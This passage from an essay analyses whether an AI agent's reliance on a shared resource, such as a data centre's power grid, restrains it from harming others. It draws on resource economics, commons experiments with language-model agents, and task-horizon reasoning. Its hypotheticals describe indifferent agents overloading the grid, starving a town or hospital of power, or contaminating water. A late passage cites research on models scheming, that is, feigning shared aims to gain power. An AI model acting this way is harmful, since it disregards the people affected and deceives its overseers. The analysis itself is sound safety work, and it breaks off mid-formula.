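People have argued for decades about whether ignorance of what they depend on is a reason to protect nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the botanist Hugh Iltis, who wrote in 1972 that we will never know which organisms will be valuable to us, so we must preserve enough of their diversity. The philosopher Elliott Sober found this "ignorance argument" lacking, according to a chapter summary by Oxford University Press. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replied that it is really an argument from probability. Reading it that way also makes better sense of an AI agent's caution, since the agent can't tell from ignorance alone how likely a thing is to matter.

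Having a substitute for something reduces an agent's reason to protect it, but some reason can remain. In *Option Value, Substitutable Species, and Ecosystem Services*, Persson (2016) argues that a species still has some value as an option for the future even if other species can do its work. It may be worth more than the project that threatens it, but it is always worth less than a species that nothing can replace. An agent might likewise look after a second substation it does not currently use, though less carefully than it would if it had only one.

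Morrow (2022), in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, argues that relying on local ecosystems for things like clean water gives people a reason to protect species worldwide only if global losses cause local ones. Some large reviews found that species numbers at local sites were not falling on average even though the global total was, because some species spread as others disappear. Other ecologists question whether the studied sites were representative. Morrow argues that the link between global and local losses is unproven, and that adding option value or a precautionary principle does not help much.

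An AI agent's cooling water might come from a reservoir that a forest keeps free of mud. A plantation of one common tree might keep the water just as clear, so the agent's need for clear water would not protect the rare species now living in the forest.

Humans are also the obvious test of Neyer's claim, because they are intelligent, depend on nature and are unsure which parts of it they need. This combination of dependence and ignorance has not stopped them from harming it. Morrow cites an estimate that about a quarter of the species in the best-studied groups face extinction. The comparison is imperfect, because billions of people make separate decisions and a single AI might plan better.

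### On the chain, coupled to it, or off it

An assessor can sort harms by their overlap with the agent's dependency chain. A harm is on the chain if it damages something the agent needs. A harm is coupled to the chain if it damages something the agent does not need, but the damage can spread to something the agent needs. Every other harm is off the chain. The table sorts some harms that an agent in the data centre might cause.

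| Harm | Overlap | Effect on the agent's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overloading the substation that feeds the data centre and the town | On the chain | Stops once backup power runs out |
| Shutting down gas wells that supply the power plant | On the chain | May stop days later |
| A forest fire near the power line | Coupled | Stops if the fire reaches the line and backup power runs out |
| An outbreak of disease in the town | Coupled | Suffers if technicians fall ill |
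| Generator fumes drifting over a distant suburb | Off the chain | None |
| Warm waste water killing fish downstream | Off the chain | None |
| A blackout on a separate grid that none of its suppliers use | Off the chain | None |

Distance is a poor guide to whether a harm falls on something the agent uses. An AI population with decades of work to do may depend on a chip factory on another continent, but it does not depend on a retired couple living across the road from its data centre.

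Coupled harms are the hardest to sort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves them out because its regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, though they admit that the real world has no such boundaries. For example, suddenly losing the town's demand could destabilise the grid, so the agent has a reason not to cut everyone off at once. It could still cut them off one district at a time while the power plants reduced their output. Coupling therefore protects people mainly from careless damage, since a more skilful agent can often do the same damage without harming itself.

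### Keeping one's own supply while others lose theirs

During the 2021 Texas blackout, grid operators protected the shared power grid by cutting off some of its users. An indifferent agent with the same control could put the data centre it uses on the list of critical users and leave a hospital off.

Whether the harm reaches the agent depends on how finely it can separate its own electricity supply from everyone else's. Once it can separate them, it no longer depends on the town's electricity. It could do this by controlling the grid's switches. A dedicated line, a contract that gives the data centre priority in a shortage, or its own generator would have a similar effect, and an agent or its owner could arrange any of these legally.

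An agent may also need only some qualities of a resource. A data centre can cool its machines with water that is unsafe to drink, provided the water does not clog or corrode the equipment. If an agent that relied on the data centre contaminated the town's reservoir with something harmless to pumps and pipes, residents could no longer drink the water, but the data centre could still use it for cooling. An assessor who listed only "water" as a shared need would wrongly expect the agent to avoid this. The assessor should record how much water the agent needs and how clean it must be.

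A technician who repairs the servers is on the chain the agent depends on, but the agent needs only her work and could mistreat her to get it. Ngo pointed out that many rulers have got cheap labour by enslaving people. The technician's children are coupled to the chain, since she may stop coming to work if they are in danger. A neighbour who has nothing to do with the data centre is off the chain, unless he catches a disease that could spread to her.

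## Weighing what the agent would lose against what it would gain

An agent may take a step that endangers its own supply if it gains enough by doing so. The rule below illustrates the comparison. Real agents may not calculate anything like this, but the rule shows which quantities matter and how they combine. An agent that follows it refrains from the step when

G < p × v × min(d, T) × (1 − s)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
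| --- | --- | --- |
| G | What the agent gains from the step | 300 |
| p | How much the step adds to the chance of an outage | 0.2 |
| v | Value of a day's work to the agent's objective | 100 |
| d | Length of the outage, in days | 20 |
| T | Remaining need, the days for which the objective will still require the power | 50 |
| s | Share of the work that a substitute could carry during the outage | 0 |

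The right-hand side is the loss the agent expects. It uses the smaller of *d* and *T* because the agent loses nothing from an outage once it no longer needs the power. The gain and the loss have to be in the same units, which measure how well the agent achieves its objective and need not be money.

The last premise of the argument for restraint is the inequality itself, that the loss outweighs the gain. If any of the other five premises is false, then *T*, *p* or 1 − *s* is zero, so the expected loss is zero and any gain, however small, outweighs it.

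### The data centre in numbers

Suppose the agent could deliver one batch of results early, a gain worth 300, by running every machine through the evening peak. The overload would add a 20 per cent chance of a 20-day blackout. In a blackout the agent would lose 20 days' work at 100 a day, or 2,000, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 2,000 = 400. This is more than the gain of 300, so the agent refrains.

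Now suppose a day of the agent's regular work is worth only 70, and the early batch is still worth 300. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × 70 × 20 = 280, so the agent goes ahead. Its behaviour changes because *v* has dropped below 75, the value at which the expected loss equals the gain. The grid is no stronger than before, and the agent needs it for just as long.

The town loses 1,000 units for each day without power, so its expected loss from the step is 0.2 × 1,000 × 20 = 4,000 units. This loss is the same whether a day's work is worth 100 or 70, and the agent leaves it out of its calculation.

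The example works only if the gain is separate from the daily work. If the gain were three extra days of the same work, *G* would fall with *v*, from 300 to 210, and the agent would still refrain because 210 is less than 280. An assessor therefore needs to know the source of the gain as well as its size.

The agent also acts on its own estimate of *p*. If it believed the added risk was 10 per cent, it would expect to lose only 200 and would go ahead even with *v* at 100. The rule also treats a day without power as a day's work lost for good. The actual loss would be smaller if the agent could catch up afterwards and nobody minded the delay, and larger if the crash destroyed weeks of unsaved results.

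### Care in proportion to the agent's own loss

With *v* at 100, the agent and the town would together lose 1,100 a day in the blackout, and the agent counts one-eleventh of that. It takes the step for any gain over 400, although the gain would have to exceed 4,400 to outweigh everyone's losses. Economists call the uncounted part an externality, a loss that someone's decision imposes on other people.

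Refraining from the full overload doesn't mean leaving the town safe, because the agent can also choose a smaller one. Suppose it can keep all, half or a quarter of the extra machines on, and that the risk falls faster than the gain:

| Extra machines running | Agent's gain | Added risk | Agent's expected loss | Agent's net result | Town's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 300 | 20% | 400 | −100 | 4,000 |
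| Half | 200 | 5% | 100 | +100 | 1,000 |
| A quarter | 120 | 2% | 40 | +80 | 400 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gains most by running half the machines, so its dependence on the grid removes three-quarters of the risk to the town. The agent's net gain of 100 still comes with an expected loss of 1,000 to the town. If the agent counted the town's losses as its own, it would leave the extra machines off.

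Reducing the risk by one percentage point lowers the agent's expected loss by 20 and the town's by 200. The agent would give up as much as 20 for that reduction, although it is worth 220 to the agent and the town combined. The agent therefore takes only as much care as its own loss warrants, which may be far less than the total harm warrants.

The gap can be narrower. An AI population whose work in the same data centre was worth 10,000 a day would take into account ten-elevenths of the total loss, and it would be very careful with the substation when pursuing a gain of 300. But this care depends on what the agent itself would lose, so a hospital on the grid would be no safer than a row of empty warehouses.

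A penalty for the damage could narrow the gap. With *v* at 70, the agent's expected loss is 20 less than its gain, so a penalty of slightly more than 5 units per day of blackout, about half a per cent of the town's loss, would make it refrain. To deter the agent from every step that does more harm than good, the penalty would have to equal the town's full loss of 1,000 a day. The agent's objective would also have to include the company's bills. Both the penalty and the agent's need for power would then protect the town.

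### An owner who profits from exhausting a resource

Making one party bear the whole loss isn't always enough to keep a resource safe. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this for fish and whales in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973). A sole owner has no competitors and suffers the whole loss of future catches, but may still make the most money by catching every last animal.

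Clark's owner wants the largest present value, meaning the total of all future profits after discounting later ones. The discount rate δ is the yearly return the owner could earn elsewhere. The maximum growth rate *r* is the fastest the population can grow in a year, relative to its size. In the simplest version of the model, exhausting the stock is the most profitable plan if:

1. the price stays the same however much the owner sells;
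2. the cost of catching an animal stays the same however few are left;
3. the last animal still sells for more than it costs to catch;
4. δ is greater than *r*.

Suppose a stock of fish would sell for 1,000 after costs and grows by at most 5 per cent a year, while other investments pay 10 per cent. If the owner keeps the stock and sells only the growth, the owner earns at most 50 a year. Selling all the fish and investing the money would earn 100 a year indefinitely. The same holds for a single fish, since its value grows by at most 5 per cent a year in the sea, while the money from selling it would grow by 10 per cent. If other investments paid only 3 per cent, selling everything would earn 30 a year, and the owner would do better to keep a breeding stock.

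Usually, though, the last few animals are hard to find, so the cost of catching them rises as the stock shrinks. Clark's condition for extinction is then stricter. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, quotes it from Clark's other 1973 paper: extinction follows whenever the discount rate is more than twice the maximum reproductive potential, provided the last animal is still worth catching.

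The factor of two arises because an animal left in the sea benefits the owner in two ways. It adds to the stock's growth, which is worth at most *r* a year, and it makes the other animals cheaper to catch. If the last animal is still profitable to catch and costs rise ever more steeply as the stock shrinks, this saving is worth less than another *r*. The total return from leaving an animal is then less than 2*r*, so an owner who can earn more than that elsewhere has no financial reason to leave any.

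In the fish example, 10 per cent is exactly twice 5 per cent, not more than twice, so the example works only if the cost of catching fish stays the same. For blue whales, Struben uses a maximum reproductive potential of about 10 per cent, which would put the stricter threshold at a return of 20 per cent. An essay from the University of Houston illustrates the result with an imagined company that killed every blue whale in 1960 and now earns more in interest than it would if it were still whaling.

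Economists have disputed how often the conditions hold. Sinn (1982) argued that even a very slow-growing species should not become extinct if harvesting gets harder as the stock falls, in the way an earlier fishery economist had assumed. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that profit rises in step with the catch. In their model, an interest rate above the growth rate leads to extinction only if the initial stock is small. If the initial stock is large enough, extinction need not be the best plan even at an infinite interest rate, because an owner who cares only about today may still not want to flood the market.

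Decades later, a 2010 comment in the journal *Land Economics*, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied to Clark and two colleagues that no one can assume a private owner will exterminate a fish population. It found that the most profitable stock may be larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch, even when the discount rate is far above the growth rate. Clark's result therefore shows that sole ownership does not guarantee that a fish population will survive, but it does not show that owners generally destroy what they own.

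### What carries over to an impatient agent

An impatient agent gives less weight to results the later they come. In Clark's model, impatience and a high outside return have the same effect, because both make future catches count for less. This part of the model carries over to AI agents, which can need a resource, control it completely and foresee its loss, and still use it up because the gain comes sooner than the loss.

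An impatient agent's need for the grid is a weaker restraint on steps that slowly wear out equipment than on steps that trip a switch at once, because the agent gives later losses less weight. Suppose the agent in the data centre gives each day's results 2 per cent less weight than the previous day's, and would gain 300 by acting. If a 20-day blackout would start at once, the agent's expected loss would be about 332, and it would still refrain. But the overload might only weaken a transformer, so that the blackout started 20 days later. The expected loss would then be about 222, and the agent would go ahead. An agent that weighted all days equally would put the loss at 400 in both cases.

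A resource that is already failing gets even less protection. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988) considers species that die out once their numbers fall below a minimum. If the stock starts small enough, the best plan is to harvest all of it, whatever the discount rate. Similarly, if the agent expects a substation to fail soon anyway, the step adds little to the chance of an outage, so *p* is small and even a very patient agent has little to lose.

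The comparison of growth with outside returns applies less well to the agent. Clark's owner makes money from the animals killed, whereas the agent gains from the extra computing and gets nothing for a burnt-out substation. A grid also has no natural growth rate to compare with 10 per cent, and people can repair it, which is why the blackout in the example ends after 20 days. An agent running a business can invest what it gains, so it is more like Clark's owner, but an agent with a single job may have nowhere to invest.

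Clark's result also fails for an agent that is perfectly patient and will need the resource forever. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) and *Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* (2026) both study a harvester who wants the highest average yield over an endless future, without discounting. Such a harvester never does best by exhausting the stock, because an exhausted stock yields nothing from then on.

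Both halves of that description are necessary. Planning ahead is not enough. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021) gives examples of harvesters who coordinate, allow for future harvests and still deplete the resource. Its model has a fixed end date, as do most agents' jobs. Chance can also make discounting more dangerous. *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* quotes earlier work on randomly fluctuating populations, which found that driving the population extinct immediately is often the most profitable plan, even at discount rates below the level that simpler models treat as critical.

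Even a perfectly patient harvester preserves only what it needs. In the 2018 model, the harvester's best plan is to immediately reduce the population to a certain level, then catch just enough to keep it from rising. Other people who lived off the larger population would lose most of it on the first day.

*Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* models a harvester under an external quota that depends on the size of the stock. The harvester's best plan can be to take the full quota all the time, however small the population gets. The stock's safety then depends on whoever set the quota. If the evening power of an agent in the data centre were capped, the agent might likewise always use the full allowance, so the grid operator would have to set the cap low enough to protect the town.

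## Adjusting for other users of the same resource

So far the example has involved only one agent in the data centre. Suppose now that four agents with separate jobs share the building, and each can run extra machines through the evening peak. Running them is worth 300 to the agent that does it and adds 0.05 to the chance of a 20-day blackout. A day's work is still worth 100 to each agent.

By the rule in the previous section, each agent goes ahead because its gain of 300 exceeds the loss it expects from its own step, which is 0.05 × 100 × 20 = 100. When all four do this, the added risk reaches 0.2. Each agent gains 300 but expects to lose 400, so on average it ends up 100 worse off than if they had all held back. The town's expected loss is 4,000, the same as from the single agent's full overload.

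The agents need not be short-sighted for this to happen. The table gives one agent's expected result, depending on what the others do.

| Other agents that go ahead | This agent holds back | This agent goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +200 |
| 1 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 |
| 3 | −300 | −100 |

In every row, the agent ends up 200 better off if it takes the step. The four agents together lose 400 as a result, but the agent that takes the step bears only 100 of that loss. So an agent that depends completely on the grid and foresees everything in the table could still take the step.

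A larger user has more reason to hold back. If one agent's work were worth 400 a day, turning on its extra machines would cost it 400, so it would leave them off. The other three would still go ahead, and the town would face three-quarters of the original risk.

### Rules that users enforce on one another

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that the tragedy is avoidable. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) summarises her work as showing that communities have sustained shared resources through monitoring, graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules) and governance at several levels.

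In the data centre, a penalty of more than 200 would make each agent hold back. If the grid operator's meters detected only half the overloads, the penalty would have to exceed 400.

Monitoring can also work without a penalty if the agents face the same choice every evening. Suppose all four agents hold back, but each will stop for good once anyone cheats. An agent that cheats then gains 200 once and loses 100 on every later evening. Ignoring the chance that a blackout interrupts the series, an agent that will need the grid for more than two further evenings loses more than it gains by cheating. This arrangement uses the agents' dependence on the grid, but it also requires each agent to see what the others did and to believe that they will respond.

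### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could manage a shared resource by themselves. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The five agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month from a full lake without depleting it, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. A run lasts at most 12 months.

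Two other tasks use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how much to produce, knowing that production pollutes a shared river.

The team tested fifteen models of the time. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 8 of its 15 runs across the three tasks, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7, GPT-4-turbo with 6, Qwen-110B with 3 and GPT-4 with 1. Most of the others collapsed within a month or two.

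Among the models that sometimes succeeded, agents that could not communicate overused the resource by 22 per cent more than agents that could. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below what the resource could sustain.

The team also tried a prompt based on the question "What if everybody does that?" They told the agents that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups survived four months longer on average. The question makes an agent compare only the top left of the table above (0) with the bottom right (−100). But the prompt also included the sustainable amount, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out. That may account for much of the improvement, because models that had to choose a harvest on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Bad arithmetic probably caused some of the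 collapses more than selfishness did.

In one variation, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was much like an indifferent agent, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

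*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery simulation with three runs per set-up. Large models again sustained the fishery with or without the extra prompt, while small models failed without the prompt. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them.

### What newer models do

Some later models handle a simple commons easily. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents drew on a pool of money that doubled each round up to a cap. Groups of GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in all five of their runs, while groups of o4-mini did so in two of five. The payoffs made restraint fairly easy, though, because an agent that took one more unit gained 1 but immediately lost 0.75 from its own share of what remained. In the data centre, an agent's own loss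 cancels only a third of its gain.

Borah then let one agent move last, with no limit on how much it could take. GPT-5's groups collapsed in every run, after about four rounds. They had always survived when the last mover had the same limit as everyone else, so the limit apparently kept them from collapsing. GPT-4o's groups survived with or without the limit.

A single antisocial agent can cause a group to fail. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that groups of five agents running an ordinary model lasted the year in all five runs of a GovSim fishery. When the experimenters replaced one agent with a model trained to be antisocial, no group lasted the year in 15 runs.

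Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the data centre. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each manage a household-like user that produces electricity by day and needs it at night. After using their own supply, the four users together need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve that partly refills itself. The agents are told to keep their own service running and warned that heavy use can reduce future capacity for the whole group, but they cannot talk to each other or see what the others took.

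All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could replace 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round, but effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs when it could replace at most 9.17. Between 93 and 99 per cent of the resulting shortfall came in the last 12 of the 24 rounds, so the agents that had drained the reserve also ran short of power. They could have avoided this by switching off some equipment or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

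The team calculated that a single planner acting for all four users would have kept the reserve, as would four self-interested users who gave each round 95 per cent of the weight of the one before. At 90 per cent, self-interested users would have drained it, much as the models did. Dependence can therefore still restrain users who share a resource if they are few and patient and continue to use it, because each one's own future losses can be enough. The models may have drained the reserve because they were impatient or because they didn't understand how it refills, but the experiment doesn't show which. The agents also had a fallback, because the public grid covered any shortfall at a higher cost.

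More reasoning does not reliably help. In that experiment it greatly reduced Gemini's overuse but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had agents decide how much to contribute to a common fund and whether to join a system of penalties. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended towards individually rational strategies that left the group worse off. An agent that understands the table above better may see more clearly that going ahead is in its interest.

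The number of users matters too. If 64 agents shared the added risk of 0.2 equally, each would expect to lose only about 6 from its own step. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small recent models write strategies as computer programs, some with selfish instructions and some with public-spirited ones. Simulated users then copied whoever earned most. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, groups of four sharing a resource ended at 91 per cent and groups of 64 at 15 per cent. Real users might be slower to switch strategies, so this is better evidence that larger groups would do worse than of how much worse they would do.

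In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a GovSim fishery wrote their own laws as short programs and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, though chance could explain the increase after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws hardly helped, and only one run in 40 succeeded.

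Two changes each raised that to 11 runs in 40. When the agents were allowed to reason for longer, the group removed members in all 11 successful runs. When they started with a common treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Agents usually voted down laws that named someone for removal, but the results show that users can save a resource by shutting people out of it. Agents that made rules for the grid might shut out the town, which would not have a vote.

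### Wikipedia's servers and the text on the web

AI developers are already straining a shared resource that they need. They train models on Wikipedia and on the images and other files that its volunteers collect, which they gather with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand has grown significantly since early 2024, especially for the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs these sites, reported that bandwidth used for multimedia downloads had risen by 50 per cent since January 2024. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* notes that the extra traffic could slow the sites down for readers.

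Crawlers cost more to serve than people do. Readers mostly want popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages that must come from its main data centres. According to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), Wikimedia found that bots made about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view causes roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

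Open-source software projects face similar pressure with fewer means to handle it. Willis and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that crawlers accidentally knocked offline. Developers who run crawlers often need these sites, because their models learn to program from public code.

Much of this load is avoidable. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in April 2025 that Wikipedia offers its content as bulk downloads, so there is no excuse for crawling it. But a company that switched to the downloads would have to do the work of switching, while everyone, including its competitors, would benefit from a faster Wikipedia.

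Ostrom's remedies are hard to apply here because they depend on knowing who did what. Wikimedia explains in slides for an internet engineering meeting that it struggles to tell bots apart because anyone can pretend to be a particular company's crawler. Its countermeasures can also affect harmless users. It does not want to close off access to Wikipedia, so it asks heavy users to pay for a service that suits their needs and helps fund the sites.

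Text on the web may also be a shared resource for training, since AI systems write a growing part of it and later models may train on what they write. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on text from the one before. The models got steadily worse and lost rare material first. If this happened on the web, each developer would bear only a small part of the damage its own model's text caused.

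Researchers dispute how likely model collapse is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that tests of this kind usually discard the original data at each step. When they kept the human text and added the AI text to it, the models did not collapse. The web is closer to that case because old text mostly stays available, though the proportion of human text could still shrink. Developers can also filter their training data or keep copies of older text. These measures would protect their models but would not help people who have to read a worse web.

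### When many copies act as one owner

The four agents would behave like a single owner if each counted the others' losses as its own. Each step would then bring a loss of 400 and a gain of 300, so all four would hold back. Copies of the same model don't necessarily do this. Four copies that are each told to "finish your job" have different goals, because each has a different job. The copies that drained the energy reserve were in this position.

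Copies with separate goals might still hold back if each were certain that the others would choose as it did. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that identical agents do not necessarily reason this way. Five copies of one Qwen model played the GovSim tasks without communicating. When prompted to predict the others' choices and respond, each copy predicted that the others would harvest, which gave it a reason to harvest first. These groups survived an average of 32 per cent of the 12 rounds. Another prompt told each copy to determine whether they were all drawing on the same resource, and then to find a way of dividing it that every other copy could also arrive at. Those groups survived an average of 85 per cent of the rounds.

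An owner can also account for the costs its agents impose on one another. If one company ran all four, it could cap their evening use or charge each of them 400 in its internal accounts for an overload. This would make them as careful as a single agent with the combined stake, but no more so, because the accounts would still leave out the town's 4,000.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, are more hopeful about agents that share a goal. They imagine a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. While baking a cake, the chef doesn't know what the next customers will order, so she avoids wasting ingredients or ruining tools that other dishes might need. She puts the eggs back where the other cooks will look for them. Almost every dish needs clean plates and counter space, so she keeps these available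 to everyone instead of grabbing them for herself.

Several cooks with a shared goal have the same reason to look after their kitchen as a single owner would. Agents working for one company towards one result would likewise have reason to leave each other enough power. A commenter on the essay objected that the shared goal alone explains this, since any two agents that know they want the same thing will coordinate. If the cooks ran rival restaurants from one kitchen, each would care about clean counters only as far as dirty ones slowed its own orders. Wentworth and Lorell accept a related limit, that their chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. Like the taxi driver, the town is outside the shared goal, but it does share a power supply with the agents.

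To go further, they propose an AI that avoids interfering with anything that most goals require, whoever has the goal. Such an AI might not need a final goal of its own. The same commenter expected it to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals. The reply was that it would build these things only where doing so did not interfere with other agents' plans, and would let those agents use them.

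As the essay acknowledges, nobody has yet worked out these constraints formally. An agent that followed them would leave the town its evening electricity, because the residents need power for almost anything they might want to do. But this restraint would come from the agent's design rather than its own need for the grid.

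## Finding when the agent stops needing the resource

So far, the single agent with the data centre to itself has had 50 days of work left, far longer than the 20-day blackout it risks. If the job runs down while everything else stays the same, running every machine through one evening peak still gains the agent 300 and adds a 20 per cent chance of a blackout. Under the decision rule, the agent can lose only the days of work it still has to do in a blackout.

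| Days of work left | Agent's expected loss | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 400 | Holds back |
| 20 | 400 | Holds back |
| 18 | 360 | Holds back |
| 15 | 300 | Has no reason to prefer either |
| 10 | 200 | Goes ahead |
| 1 | 20 | Goes ahead |

The town's expected loss from the step is 4,000 in every row. The agent needs the grid as much each day as it did at the start, but it has fewer days left.

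The break-even point is G ÷ (p × v), here 300 ÷ 20 = 15 days. A gain of 100 would tempt the agent only in the last five days. Any gain, however small, outweighs the loss close enough to the end, so the last part of a bounded task is always the least protected.

The gain may also shrink towards the end, since an agent with two days left cannot save three, but it doesn't shrink enough to restrain the agent here. If the extra computing only saved days of work, it could still save up to 200 with two days left, against an expected loss of 40.

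If the agent can choose a smaller overload, it becomes less careful as the end approaches. Its best choice is to run half the extra machines with 50 days left, but all of them with six days or fewer left, which raises the town's expected loss from 1,000 to 4,000.

### Damage that appears after the job is done

Some damage takes time to appear. Suppose again that the overload only weakens a transformer, so any blackout starts 20 days later. If a perfectly patient agent has 30 days of work left, only 10 days of the blackout would fall within the job, so its expected loss is 200 and it goes ahead.

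With 20 days or fewer left, the expected loss is zero, so the agent would weaken the transformer for any gain, even if the blackout were certain to follow. For slow damage, an assessor should therefore subtract the delay from the remaining need before applying the rule.

An agent that has finished also has no reason to repair earlier damage. A grid it no longer needs is worth nothing to it, like the last bit in the Bit Universe, so it would not use even a minute of computing to undo an earlier overload.

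### How long different agents go on needing the grid

| Agent | Remaining need |
| --- | --- |
| Has a one-off task | The rest of the task |
| Has repeated tasks that count towards one objective | The rest of the series |
| Has repeated tasks that each count separately | The rest of the current task |
| Has an open-ended goal | No end |
| Will give way to a successor | Until the replacement, unless the successor's work counts in its objective |

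Two agents doing the same series of tasks in the same place can stop needing a shared resource at different times, depending on whether their objectives cover the whole series or each task separately. If the objective covers the series, the agent still needs the resource for later tasks, so damaging it today would hurt tomorrow's work. If each task counts separately, the agent stops needing the resource near the end of every task, and its dependence then no longer restrains it from causing damage, even though it or a copy of it will be using the same resource the next day.

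Coding agents often work one task at a time. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight stages. At each later stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code. It received that code and the new requirements but no record of the previous conversation, and its instructions were only to solve the current stage.

In 77 per cent of runs, the code's complexity became increasingly concentrated in functions that were already complicated, which makes later changes harder. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from first to last, perhaps partly because there was more code to read. Prompts that asked for better code produced a cleaner first version, which then deteriorated just as fast. The agents were damaging code that their own later work relied on. The experiment doesn't show whether they lacked a reason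 to care about the next stage or the skill to prepare for it.

An agent with an open-ended goal never reaches a final period when it can damage the grid without setting back its own work. A 20-day blackout always delays it by 20 days, and slow damage always takes effect while it still needs the grid. But lengthening an agent's horizon to get this restraint would do more harm than good, because an agent that always needs the grid has more reason to seize it or build its own.

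An assessor can't always infer from a deadline how much longer the agent will need the resource, either. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith asks when a model's goals will extend beyond the training episode, the period whose results training directly pushes the model to care about. He points out that making a model indifferent to everything after some date may take extra work that developers don't know how to do. A model given five minutes for a maths problem may still care afterwards whether someone solves it. But developers can design training to punish goals that extend beyond the episode, and Carlsmith thinks the length of the training tasks also matters.

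One worry is that models may pretend to share their developers' aims so that they can gain power later. An agent with such a goal would stay careful with the grid after its job had ended, because it would still need the grid for a purpose its developers would not want.

### Caring about the next agent's work

Suppose the company plans to replace the agent with a newer model on day 30 of a 50-day job. If the agent's objective is to get the job done, no matter who does it, it needs the grid for all 50 days. If its objective covers only its own work, it needs the grid only until day 30, and the objective gives it no more reason to keep the power on for its successor's 20 days than for the town.

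*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) includes a small version of this problem in a gridworld, a simulated grid that an agent moves through one square at a time. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. The first agent's reward includes the second agent's expected reward, multiplied by a weight that the experimenters choose. When the weight is zero, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can never finish.

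In a version where both agents work at the same time, the first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and keeps the second from losing 90. The first agent returns it as soon as the weight it gives to the second agent's points exceeds 1/90. A very small weight would have been enough, but the first agent's own task gave those points no weight at all.

An agent can have a selfish reason to return the key if it expects to do the next task itself, or if its owner checks the hook before paying. In either case, the agent needs the key for a little longer. Otherwise, an agent that is indifferent to its successor has no reason to return it.

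### When everyone knows which evening is the last

The end of a job also affects agents that restrain one another. Each of the four agents sharing the data centre threatened to stop holding back permanently if any of them cheated. Under that threat, an agent that cheated gained 200 once and lost 100 on every later evening. The threat works only if the others would otherwise hold back until the end.

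If all four know that the tenth evening is the last, they have no reason to hold back on it, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. On the ninth evening, each agent knows that everyone will go ahead on the tenth whatever it does now, so holding back gains it nothing. The same reasoning applies to the eighth evening, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) includes a short proof that, in a game where players can pay to help one another and the end is fixed and known, the only strategy that makes sense at every step is never to help.

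An uncertain end can stop this unravelling, because no evening is known to be the last. Suppose that after each evening there is a probability *q* that the agents will all need the grid for another one. The expected number of further evenings is q ÷ (1 − q), and cheating costs 100 on each. Holding back is worthwhile if

100 × q ÷ (1 − q) ≥ 200

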